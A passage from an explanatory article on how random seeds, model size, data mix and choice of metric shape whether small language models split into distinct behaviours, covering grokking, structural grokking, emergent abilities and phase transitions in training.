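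The networks in the last row followed no rule at all, which is surprising because removing the last few center-embedded statements should have favored the linear rule even more. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) offers a likely reason. Without such statements, the training data contain no clauses attached to the subject, but every diagnostic question has one. A few center-embedded statements seem to make the sentence form familiar without teaching the hierarchical rule.

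### Total variation and the horseshoe

With a more even mix of statements, many runs never settled. Their training loss and in-distribution accuracy were as steady as anyone could wish, but their diagnostic accuracy swung up and down. To measure this, Qin and colleagues used *total variation*, which adds up the changes in a curve regardless of direction. If $a_t$ is the diagnostic accuracy at the $t$-th of $T$ measurements, then

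$$\mathrm{TV}=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lvert a_{t+1}-a_t\rvert.$$

A run that scores 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, because it switches once and stays there. A run that scores 0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 has a total variation of 2.5. (Dividing by the number of changes would give the average change instead, and would rank runs of equal length in the same order.)

Qin and colleagues plotted each run's total variation against its final diagnostic accuracy, for 50 seeds on each of five data mixes. The points form a sideways horseshoe. Its two arms are stable runs, one near 0% accuracy and the other near 100%, and its bend is unstable runs that finish in between. Tense inflection gave a similar shape.

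The final score of an unstable run depends on when training stopped. A run that ends at 50% may have been at 90% some time earlier, and may have been heading for 10%. Calling such a run "half hierarchical" would wrongly suggest that the network had settled on a compromise. Training used smaller steps towards the end, which should have stabilized the runs, but some scores were still swinging when it finished.

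More runs settle when one type of statement dominates the data, and more swing when the types are balanced, though even then some commit to one rule or the other. Qin and colleagues explain this as competition between the rules that the two types of statement favour. Their explanation also fits the original version of the exercise, where all the networks first went to 0% on the diagnostic questions and some later moved towards the hierarchical rule, a delayed change known as structural grokking.

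Because of this timing, using a strict cutoff on total variation to pick out settled runs could remove good hierarchical runs along with the unstable ones. A network that starts from the linear rule and ends with the hierarchical one must have a total variation of at least 1, however cleanly it switches. One that adopts the linear rule and keeps it can have a total variation near 0 from then on.

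### Steady scores in the middle

Some networks with middling scores are stable. Qin and colleagues found this exception when they varied the diversity of the training data, defined as the number of different syntax trees among the copied statements. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" count as one tree because they have the same structure with different words.

Qin and colleagues counted a run as committed to a rule if its final diagnostic accuracy was above 95% or below 5%. When the training data included 50,000 center-embedded statements built from fewer than five trees, training was stable but the networks didn't commit to a rule. With 5 to 20 trees, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably committed to the hierarchical rule. The researchers found the same sequence when 99% of the statements were right-branching and they varied the trees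 in the remaining 1%, except that the networks with the most diverse data committed to the linear rule. The number of different trees thus affects whether networks commit to a rule, and the proportion of center-embedded statements affects which one.

The networks trained on the least diverse data memorized patterns. When all the copied statements shared a single tree, the networks applied the hierarchical rule to diagnostic sentences with that structure or a similar one. On very different structures they were right about 25% of the time, as if guessing. If 40% of a diagnostic set has familiar structures, and such a network is always right on those and guesses on the rest, it will score a steady 55%. An unstable run could also score 55% partway through training, but its behaviour would be much harder to predict.

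Networks trained on tense inflection can mix the two rules in a different way, by applying each to a different construction. Qin and colleagues tested the networks separately on sentences like "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The networks preferred the hierarchical rule on the first type whatever the training mix, but followed it on the second only if they had seen enough center-embedded sentences. Whether a network counts as committed therefore depends on which sentences the researcher tests it on.

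A network can also get a middling score by fully following a rule the researchers hadn't planned for. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. The training strings fit two rules: accept a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, or accept it only if the parentheses nest properly. The diagnostic strings all passed the first test and failed the second, as ")(" does, so a network that only counts scores 0% and one that checks nesting scores 100%. Eighteen networks scored about 55%. They accepted every string that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected those that began with a closing one, which made up about 55% of the diagnostic strings. These eighteen networks gave nearly identical answers on individual strings, which can't be seen from their overall score.

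### Two categories or a pull towards two ends

Qin and colleagues say that the diagnostic accuracies are clearly bimodal only when they exclude the unstable runs. The two groups therefore include only settled runs and don't describe all the seeds. Many runs hadn't settled after 300,000 steps. Each of these might end up in one group or the other with enough training, which would support a simple two-category account, but their swings make it hard to say which.

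The horseshoe also needs careful interpretation because accuracy has a floor and a ceiling, so the same fluctuation in a network's underlying preference changes accuracy more in the middle of the scale than at the ends. Suppose a network has a preference $s$ for the hierarchical rule and follows that rule with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If $s$ fluctuates between −1 and 1 during training, accuracy swings between 27% and 73%. If $s$ fluctuates between 5 and 7, accuracy stays between 99.3% and 99.9%. The range of $s$ is the same in both cases, but only the first network has a high total variation in accuracy. Excluding the unstable runs would then remove the middle of the accuracy distribution and leave two peaks, even if the distribution of $s$ across seeds were smooth, with a single peak at zero.

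The memorizing networks had steady middling scores, so the scale doesn't make instability inevitable. But their scores held steady because they treated different sentences differently, rather than having a steady half-preference on every sentence. Tracking the probabilities that each network gives to the two auxiliaries would be a better check, since it would show whether the runs at either end of the scale really stop changing or only appear to.

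Li and colleagues, who include all three of the researchers behind the grammar study, take the stronger view that rule-following is "a categorical phenomenon, not a continuum". They base this partly on 79 question-formation networks that differ essentially only in seed and that separate into a linear and a hierarchical cluster on a map of their diagnostic answers. The map is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was made with t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar items close together and can exaggerate the gaps between groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also reports two-peaked results across seeds in grammatical generalization.

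The parentheses results fit the categorical view less well. Li and colleagues counted a network as settled if its diagnostic accuracy stayed at or below 20%, or at or above 80%, for nearly all the rest of training. Only 53% of the networks met this standard. Eighteen of the others couldn't meet it because the rule they followed depended on the first symbol. The rest of those that fell short make up about 40% of all the networks. Only three of the 270 rejected every diagnostic string, as a network that had fully learned nesting would.

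The two peaks in the parentheses scores also reflect differences in depth among the pooled networks, as much as variation across seeds within one recipe. Of the 66 networks that scored exactly 0%, 61 had one layer, five had three layers and none had two. The two-layer networks tended towards nesting, and the three-layer networks varied enormously.

The best evidence for separate kinds comes from a smaller part of the same experiment. Thirty of the networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero. They differed only in their seeds and in the number of attention heads, which had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. Eighteen of them went by the first symbol, and the other twelve learned to count. None seems to have ended training somewhere in between. But one-layer networks that ended up counting had often passed through a stage with the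 same 55% score, and Li and colleagues confirmed from saved checkpoints that networks at this stage were almost always going by the first symbol. The two groups may therefore be two stages on one path, with eighteen networks stuck at the earlier stage.

More recent work on a different task also suggests that some intermediate networks are still partway through learning a rule. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) examines generative models that learn a parity rule, which concerns whether the number of ones in a group of digits is odd or even. With groups of four, all the seeds learned the rule suddenly and at about the same time. With groups of six, close to the limit of what the models could learn from the data, learning began anywhere from roughly 2,000 to 20,000 steps into training. One run paused near 50% accuracy before learning the rule, so a researcher who stopped training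 during the pause would have recorded an intermediate model. Some differences between runs lasted longer, though. Even with much more data, only one of three runs of an image-style architecture learned the six-digit rule.

On balance, the grammar experiments fit a continuum of commitment, with a pull towards each end, better than they fit two exclusive categories. Many networks become almost perfectly consistent, which would be surprising if they smoothly blended two habits. But the strength of the pull depends on the training data, and a network can move from one end to the other and back. In an unstable run, "linear" and "hierarchical" therefore describe individual checkpoints, each of which has fixed weights and so a definite disposition. The run as a whole has no lasting disposition, so the model a developer gets depends on the step at which training stops.

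## How do model size, training data and the choice of metric change the split?

The grammar networks settled on different rules, or on none, depending on the mix of sentences they trained on. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues examined how a split also depends on model size. They studied emergent abilities, which small language models lack and larger ones have, often with a sudden jump in between. Researchers usually look for such jumps by training one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained many at each size, changing only the seed, to see the whole distribution of scores.

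### Adding and counting past the training length

In the addition experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, with 200 seeds at each size. The models trained on sums of numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. Each digit was labeled with its position, and the model wrote the answer with the last digit first, because earlier work had found that both changes help transformers handle longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every symbol was correct.

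Zhao and colleagues varied the number of attention heads in each layer (the model's width) from one to twelve and, separately, the number of layers (its depth) from one to twelve. An attention head is a component that picks out which earlier parts of the text to use. In the smallest models, every run failed. High scores first appeared at two heads or three layers, and at many of the larger sizes the distribution of scores had two peaks, one at low scores and one at high scores. Bigger models succeeded more often, but some runs still failed at the largest sizes tested.

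The counting experiment used 250 seeds at each model size. Given "5, 9", a model had to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The training sequences had at most 30 numbers, and the test sequences had 60. One-layer models counted almost perfectly at the training length, but all of them failed at 60, regardless of width. With two layers, about a quarter of the runs failed and the rest succeeded. At the greatest widths and depths, the distribution of results no longer had a peak of failed runs.

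### A gradual chance and a sudden jump

The central argument of the paper is that a sudden jump in a skill can come from a gradual change in the chance of learning it. Suppose that, at every size, a successful run scores 90% and a failed run scores 5%. If a share $q$ of the runs succeeds, the mean score is

$$90q + 5(1-q) = 5 + 85q.$$

Now let $q$ rise in equal steps from 0.3 to 0.7 over six sizes of model:

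| Size | Share of runs that succeed | Mean score (%) | Most common score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 30.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 37.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 44.1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 50.9 | 90 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 57.7 | 90 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 64.5 | 90 |

The mean rises by 6.8 points at each step. The most common score stays at 5% for the first three sizes, then jumps to 90% at the fourth only because successes begin to outnumber failures.

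Single runs are even more misleading. A researcher who trains one model of the smallest size and one of the largest has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of seeing a jump from 5% to 90%, a 42% chance of seeing the same score for both, and a 9% chance of seeing the larger model do worse.

The addition results followed this pattern fairly well. The most common score rose sharply at a certain size, but the mean score, the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs rose more gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs first appeared.

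On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues followed individual seed numbers from one model size to the next. They measured how sudden each rise in scores was by dividing the total rise by a typical step, the square root of the median squared step. On this measure, scores of 5, 10, 15, 90 and 95 give 18, whereas a climb from 5 to 95 in four equal steps gives 4. Seed 93 had the most sudden rise and seed 205 the steadiest. But the same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in a larger model, which has more weights to fill. Each series is therefore one random draw from the distribution at each size, and seed 205's steady rise was due to chance.

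### The chance of success and the quality of success

A mean score can change because more runs succeed or because the successful runs get better. When Zhao and colleagues widened their models at a fixed depth, mean accuracy on counting first fell and then recovered, a U-shaped curve that other researchers have also seen in large language models. The average score of the successful runs, those with at least 50% accuracy, kept rising throughout, so the dip came entirely from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded.

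Suppose that 80% of the narrower models succeed with an average score of 80%, and 50% of the wider ones succeed with an average of 90%. If failed runs score 5%, the mean falls from 65% to 47.5% even though the best models have improved. A developer who trains several models and keeps the best would see an improvement, but one who trains a single model would probably see a decline.

The earlier workshop paper by Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024), *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, found that depth affected the chance of success and width improved the successful runs. In the counting results, however, width clearly affected the chance of success as well.

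The gradual account also leaves out the first appearance of success, which was abrupt. At one size every run failed, and at the next some runs scored near the top. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smaller models were below the minimum capacity the task requires. They also measured the Wasserstein distance between each size's score distribution and the largest model's, which reflects how far the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance dropped sharply when the second peak appeared, well before most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write in their plain-language summary that the switch "isn't really sudden at all". Still, the change may look sudden partly because of the sizes tested, since going from one head to two doubles the width and layers can only be added whole.

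### Could the scoring have made the peaks?

Requiring 40 digits to be right at once is a harsh way to mark a sum, and harsh marking can create jumps by itself. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this objection to emergent abilities in general. Language models produce text in small units called tokens. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, then it gets a whole answer of $L$ tokens right with probability

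$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L.$$

For an answer of 40 tokens, raising $p$ from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the expected number of wrong tokens, from 8 to 4, but accuracy stays below 2%. Raising $p$ to 0.95 brings accuracy to 13%, and raising it to 0.99 brings it to 67%. The model improves steadily, but a researcher who looks only at accuracy sees little improvement for a long time and then a large increase.

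Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The jumps in accuracy disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead. When they added more test problems, they found that the small models were slightly better than chance, though earlier results had suggested they couldn't do the task at all. In BIG-Bench, a large set of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One was exact match, and the other gave full credit if the model assigned the highest probability to the right option and none otherwise.

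That objection was about comparisons between model sizes, but it applies equally to seeds. Suppose that, across the runs of one recipe, the chance of an error on each token is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 in 10,000 and 1. This population has no distinct groups. Yet if a 40-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, about 36% of the runs would score above 90%, about 31% would score below 10%, and only a third would fall in between. The histogram would have two peaks, both produced entirely by the scoring rule.

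Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with metrics that have no cutoff. For each test problem, they took the lowest probability the model gave to any correct token, then averaged over problems. Two peaks remained, particularly on the addition task. This only partly answers Schaeffer and colleagues, because a probability can't go below 0, so a model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.001 scores almost the same as one that gives it 0.00001.

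Loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, is the better test. It is 6.9 in the first case and 11.5 in the second. Zhao and colleagues again used the worst token in each answer, since a model that makes one error in a long sequence could still have a good average. In addition, the sizes with the clearest two peaks in accuracy also had the clearest two peaks in loss. In counting, the failed runs were more scattered, and even the two-layer models, the clearest case, had only a wide bump on a long tail of high losses. The objection about the metric therefore fails for addition but still has some force for counting.

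### Learning to answer a multiple-choice question

Zhao and colleagues also looked for two peaks in larger language models, using MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on many subjects. Pretraining a language model dozens of times was too expensive, so they simulated separate runs by giving new random weights to the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights. They then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, with 20 seeds for each mixture.

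With 5% multiple-choice questions in the mixture, most models scored near 0% on the test. With 10%, they formed two groups, one near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from random guessing. With more than 20%, all the models scored above 25%.

A score near 0% is far below guessing, so these models hardly ever gave a valid answer, because they hadn't learned to respond with one of the options. In the upper group, some models had learned the format and were guessing, while others also used what they knew about the subject. The split therefore mostly reflects whether a model had learned the answer format, rather than how much it knew. In the grammar exercises, by contrast, a network scoring 0% had usually learned a rival rule.

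The high-scoring group was still separate from the rest when Zhao and colleagues plotted the models' loss on the test questions instead of their accuracy. But they had only 20 seeds per mixture, so this is weaker evidence than the hundreds of runs in the addition and counting experiments.

When Zhao and colleagues looked at loss instead of accuracy, models that had all scored near 0% formed separate clusters. All-or-nothing scoring can evidently hide peaks in the distribution as well as produce them.

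*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* reported jumps that disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error of a model's probabilities, but this doesn't always happen. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored saved checkpoints on MMLU by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This is evidence of a real turning point in training, but it doesn't directly show whether seeds split, because every run could reach the turning point at the same loss.

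### When a larger model removes the split

At the 10% mixture, where the half-billion-parameter models split, models three times as large all scored above 25%. But Zhao and colleagues trained the larger models for five passes through the data and the smaller ones for two, so size alone may not explain the difference. When they varied the mixture for the larger models, with 20 seeds each, they found two-peaked accuracy distributions there too. Increasing model size seems to change the mixture at which the split occurs, much as adding more multiple-choice questions does for a smaller model.

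In question formation, however, the split between the linear and hierarchical rules persisted in larger models. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on this task with 80 seeds per setting, again varying the statements to copy. The split probably persisted because both rules answer every training question correctly, so training on those questions doesn't push even a much larger network away from the linear rule. The models that failed on MMLU, by contrast, needed to learn the format, and extra capacity or examples helped them do so. In question formation, changing the copied statements can still affect how likely a network is to learn each rule.

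This distinction helps predict whether a split found in a small model will matter in a large one. The split will probably close as the model or its supply of examples grows if the low-scoring runs have failed to learn a skill, but there is much less reason to expect that if they have learned another rule that fits the training data just as well. Either way, the split is specific to a training recipe at a given model size and data mix. For example, the scores of Qwen2.5-0.5B fit a description of two kinds reasonably well when the mix had 10% multiple-choice questions, but poorly at 5% or above 20%.

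However, the disappearance of a peak doesn't prove that the two groups have merged. After training on plenty of multiple-choice questions, every model may have ended up in the group that has learned the format. The sample would then have one peak even if the two groups still differ in kind.

### Models pretrained separately

The Qwen models shared almost all their starting weights, so they were less independent than separately pretrained models and could have been too similar. Yang and Park found that the pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed in their geography task, and the Qwen experiment held pretraining fixed. The setup could also have produced a split that ordinary training would not. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 39.5% on MMLU before Zhao and colleagues replaced its last layers, so the experiment measured which seeds recovered a skill the researchers had removed. None of the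 models recovered it fully. Zhao and colleagues hoped that someone would repeat the test with models pretrained from scratch.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, did something close to this with the Pythia language models, using ten separately pretrained seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one task, the model saw a string, then saw it again without its last token, and had to supply that token. They counted a model as successful if it ranked the right token first at the end of training. Some seeds of the smaller models failed, but all ten succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million weights. The share of successful seeds rose with size in real pretraining runs, as Zhao and colleagues would predict.

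Baherwani and colleagues used another all-or-nothing criterion, whether the model ranks the right token first, but they also recorded that token's probability. In the run they plotted, the probability stayed very small until the model acquired the skill and then jumped, so the criterion didn't create the difference between having the skill and lacking it. With only ten models per size, it's harder to tell whether the final probabilities have two peaks across seeds.

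The main results also rest on a single test item for each task, and a model can pass one item without having the skill in general. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several strings, only seven of the ten largest models completed all of them, so models of that size still vary in ways that a single item missed. The tasks are also elementary, and neither group tested a model with more than about 1.5 billion weights, so we don't know whether more complicated skills divide the seeds of a much larger model in the same way.

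## Do new behaviours appear suddenly during training?

A change during training is sudden only relative to something else, such as the length of the run or the time between checkpoints. Researchers often call a jump in performance, like the one in the run that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, a phase transition, by analogy with freezing water. The analogy suggests that the models before and after the jump are as different as water and ice.

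Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, locate a sudden change by how sharply a curve bends. If $f(t)$ is a model's score at step $t$ and $\Delta$ is a chosen number of steps, the break is

$$\mathrm{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\Big(\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]\Big).$$

If the score rises by 1 point in the $\Delta$ steps before $t$ and by 12 points in the $\Delta$ steps after it, the value at $t$ is $12 - 1 = 11$. The break is the step with the greatest value. The formula returns a step even for a smooth curve, so it can show when a change happened but not that it was abrupt. On an S-shaped logistic curve, for example, it returns a point about 21% of the way up when $\Delta$ is small.

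### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, where numbers start again from 0 after 96. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn how the numbers were related from the equations alone. They trained it on a random half of the equations and tested it on the rest, so the test was in-distribution.

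The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. It hardly improved on the test equations until about step 100,000, and it needed almost a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking.

The improvement looks steep in the graph partly because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the distance from 100,000 to a million is the same as from 1,000 to 10,000. On an ordinary axis, the improvement could take up as much as nine-tenths of the run, so the long delay is more remarkable than the speed of the change.

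The delay also depends on the amount of data. When Power and colleagues trained networks on 25–30% of the table for a task about rearranging five objects, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to learn the rest of the table by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and test equations rose more nearly together.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, which fits a single weighted sum and so seems unable to switch between two mechanisms. A long delay before test performance rises therefore doesn't require two kinds of solution.

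### Gradual change inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs, and reconstructed its method from its weights.

The finished network treats addition as rotation. It represents a number $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and combines the angles for $a$ and $b$. It then scores each candidate answer $c$ by

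$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

For 100 + 20, the right answer $c$ is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. Then $a+b-c$ is 113, the angle is exactly $k$ full turns and the cosine is 1. At any single frequency $k$, some wrong answers also score close to 1. The network adds up the scores at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores 1 at all of them. The network performed worse when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these frequencies from its output, and slightly better when they removed all other frequencies.

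They could then use two losses to measure how much of this method the network had learned at earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output. The excluded loss is the loss on the training equations when those five frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

| Epochs | Phase | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
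| 0–1,400 | Memorization | Training loss falls, test loss stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall, training and test loss stay flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Test loss drops suddenly |

A circuit is part of a network that carries out a particular computation. In this run, the circuit for addition grew over thousands of epochs while the test loss barely moved. The test loss fell only when weight decay removed the memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual.

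The network at epoch 8,000 is an intermediate case. It fails on new equations, as it did at epoch 1,000, but it already partly uses the general method to solve the training equations. A researcher who looked only at test accuracy would classify the two checkpoints as the same kind.

Still, the total size of the weights fell sharply during cleanup, and the weights became concentrated on a few frequencies quite quickly. Whether the change looks gradual therefore depends on which internal measure is used, just as it depends on which behavioural score is used.

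The progress measures also rely on hindsight, because researchers need the finished network to know which five frequencies to track. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, notes that this is typical of such measures. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have predicted when the test loss would fall.

### Late and early learning of grammar

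In structural grokking, the delayed move to the hierarchical rule in the grammar exercises, the network starts with a simple rule instead of the memorized answers seen in the arithmetic case. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained ten seeds at each of five depths, from two to ten layers. Earlier researchers had stopped training when accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off. At that point, average accuracy on the diagnostic questions was below 40% even at the best depth. After up to 300,000 training steps, averages reached about 80% and several seeds were nearly perfect.

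Murty and colleagues describe the improvement as gradual, but their curves are averages over ten seeds, and an average can rise gradually even if every run changes suddenly. Suppose each seed jumps from 0% to 100% in a single step, the first at step 30,000, the second at step 60,000 and so on. The average then climbs by 10 points every 30,000 steps, although no network ever scores between 0% and 100%.

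They also measured the share of seeds whose accuracy ever passed 80%, which was highest at intermediate depths. This share may include runs whose accuracy later fell, since Qin and colleagues found swings in the same exercise.

Chen and colleagues studied a change that comes much earlier in training. They pretrained BERT with three seeds and analysed the first 300,000 steps. In every run, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

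Both changes remained abrupt when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous metrics, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the abruptness. This is good evidence for a fast transition. There is no sign of a split between seeds, since all three changed at about the same time and in the same way.

### Phases and detours

If training passes through distinct phases, a statistical model might find them without a definition of them in advance. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this by fitting a hidden Markov model to 14 summaries of a network's weights, such as their average size and spread. The model assigns each checkpoint to one of a few hidden states and estimates the probability of moving from one state to another. They trained networks from 40 random seeds for each task.

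In modular addition, every run started in the same state and reached a low loss in the same later state. Some runs went directly from one to the other, while others passed through one or two extra states and learned the general method thousands of epochs later. Just after memorization, the weights shrank moderately in the fast runs and either too little or too much in the slow runs. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and time spent there is associated with slower learning.

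The share of time that each run spent in each state accounted for about 98% of the variation in how long the run took to learn. However, the calculation uses the whole run, including the time before it improved, so it doesn't forecast which runs will be slow.

The detours depended on the training recipe. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalization, which keeps the sizes of a network's internal signals steady, and used smaller batches, the networks learned addition about 30 times faster and all followed the same path. They also took an image classifier that normally followed one path and removed two components that stabilize training. Its runs then took either a fast route, with a mean learning time of 3,530 steps, or a slow one, with a mean of 7,260.

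The hidden states are weak evidence for distinct phases because Hu and colleagues assumed from the start that training moves between discrete states. Their method divided the image classifier's normal training into a chain of states, even though they describe that training as smooth. The forks are more informative, since the method didn't find them in every task. But in modular addition the branches join up again, so the runs reach the same solution in different ways and at different speeds.

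### Onset times across seeds

Language models trained on ordinary text from different seeds seem to change at roughly the same time. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the PolyPythias models began giving non-random answers to test questions at about step 1,000, whatever their size or seed. Only two of the 50 runs ended with accuracies far from those of other runs of the same size, and they were also the only two whose loss spiked during training.

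Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how nine seeds of the smallest of these models, Pythia-14M, handle ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". At each of the 154 checkpoints, they measured how well the model's internal representations predicted people's judgements of whether two uses of a word were related, and how much attention the model gave to the word that settles the meaning.

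All nine seeds improved sharply at similar checkpoints, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The location of the mechanism varied, however, with the most attentive head in the third layer in about half the seeds and in the fourth layer in the rest. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) also reports very similar development in four seeds of an even smaller model.

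However, the checkpoints are too far apart to show how closely the seeds agree in timing. Steps 1,000 and 2,000 are consecutive checkpoints, so one seed could have changed at step 1,100 and another at step 1,900. Van der Wal and colleagues tested their models at even fewer points, with no tests between steps 1,000 and 3,000 and then only one every 10,000 steps. The seeds also share a schedule for the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, and this may help synchronize them.

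Changing at the same time doesn't make the seeds alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. For each piece of text, they measured how far apart two models' predictions of the next token were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

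Here $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to token $s$. The divergence is 0 if these probabilities are the same for every token. If one model gives two tokens 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, it is about 0.51.

Between steps 16 and 256, models trained from different seeds became much more alike, because they were all learning how common each token is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, and after that slowly became more alike again. The smallest models were about as far apart at the end of training as at the start. The loss fell throughout, so the models kept getting better at predicting text even while they became less similar.

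Consistent with this, van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement between seeds on test questions peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. Neither result shows that the seeds form groups, because two tight groups and an even scatter can have the same average divergence.

In small artificial tasks, onset times vary much more. Some of the addition networks learned thousands of epochs before others, and in the six-digit parity task learning began anywhere from about 2,000 to 20,000 steps into training. Such delays can create two peaks in the distribution of scores across seeds. If onset times were spread evenly over that range and each network took 360 steps to go from low to high accuracy, then at step 11,000, 48% of the seeds would have high scores, 50% would have low scores and 2% would be in between. Every seed would have learned the rule by step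 20,360, so the two groups would be early and late learners of the same rule.

### Two peaks from one continuous change

A single run can produce two peaks in a similar way. Suppose that the rate at which a model shows some behaviour, such as giving harmful answers, follows a logistic curve:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}.$$

Here $t_0$ is the midpoint of the change and $k$ sets its speed. The rate is 10% when $k(t-t_0)=-\ln 9$ and 90% when $k(t-t_0)=\ln 9$. The time between these two points is therefore

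$$\frac{2\ln 9}{k}\approx\frac{4.4}{k}.$$

Now let $k$ be 1 per checkpoint interval, and suppose that the run has 100 checkpoints with the midpoint halfway between the 50th and the 51st. These are the rates around the middle:

| Checkpoint | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate (%) | 3 | 8 | 18 | 38 | 62 | 82 | 92 | 97 |

Of the 100 checkpoints, 48 have rates below 10%, 48 have rates above 90%, and only four are in between. A histogram of the rates therefore has a tall peak at each end, even though they come from one model that changed continuously from start to finish.

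Saving ten times as many checkpoints wouldn't remove the peaks from the histogram. About 44 checkpoints would then fall between 10% and 90%, but they would still be only about 4% of the total. The extra checkpoints would make the curve easy to see if the rates were plotted in order, but a histogram discards the order.

A slow change can also give two peaks. If $k$ is 0.04, the rate rises gradually from 12% to 88% over the whole run, but 31 checkpoints have rates between 12% and 32%, 20 between 40% and 60%, and 31 between 68% and 88%. Fewer checkpoints fall in the middle because a logistic curve is steepest there, so the rate passes through that range faster.

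The relative heights of the peaks depend on which training steps the checkpoints come from. If a behaviour appears between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a Pythia run, 12 of the 154 available checkpoints come before the change and 142 after it. For most models, Rivière and Trott used a selection of 20 checkpoints, 12 from before this point and 8 from after. For the same run, the low peak would contain 8% of the checkpoints in the full set and 60% in the selection.

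Two peaks in a histogram of checkpoints from one run are therefore evidence that the behaviour changed quickly compared with the length of the run. A continuous change in a single tendency could produce the same histogram, so the peaks are not evidence of two kinds of model. The same is true of checkpoints pooled from several runs, if the runs change in the same way.

### Evidence that would show two kinds

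A fast transition could still mark a real boundary, and the evidence for one would be stronger if models didn't go back once they had changed. Many of the changes described so far fail this test. The unstable grammar networks swing between rules, and all but the largest PolyPythias models lost some accuracy between about steps 10,000 and 100,000. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that a theory of grokking by Vikrant Varma and colleagues correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method returns to memorization when training continues on too few examples. Even a change that never reversed would be only weak evidence of a boundary, because continuous quantities can also change in just one direction, as a child's height does.

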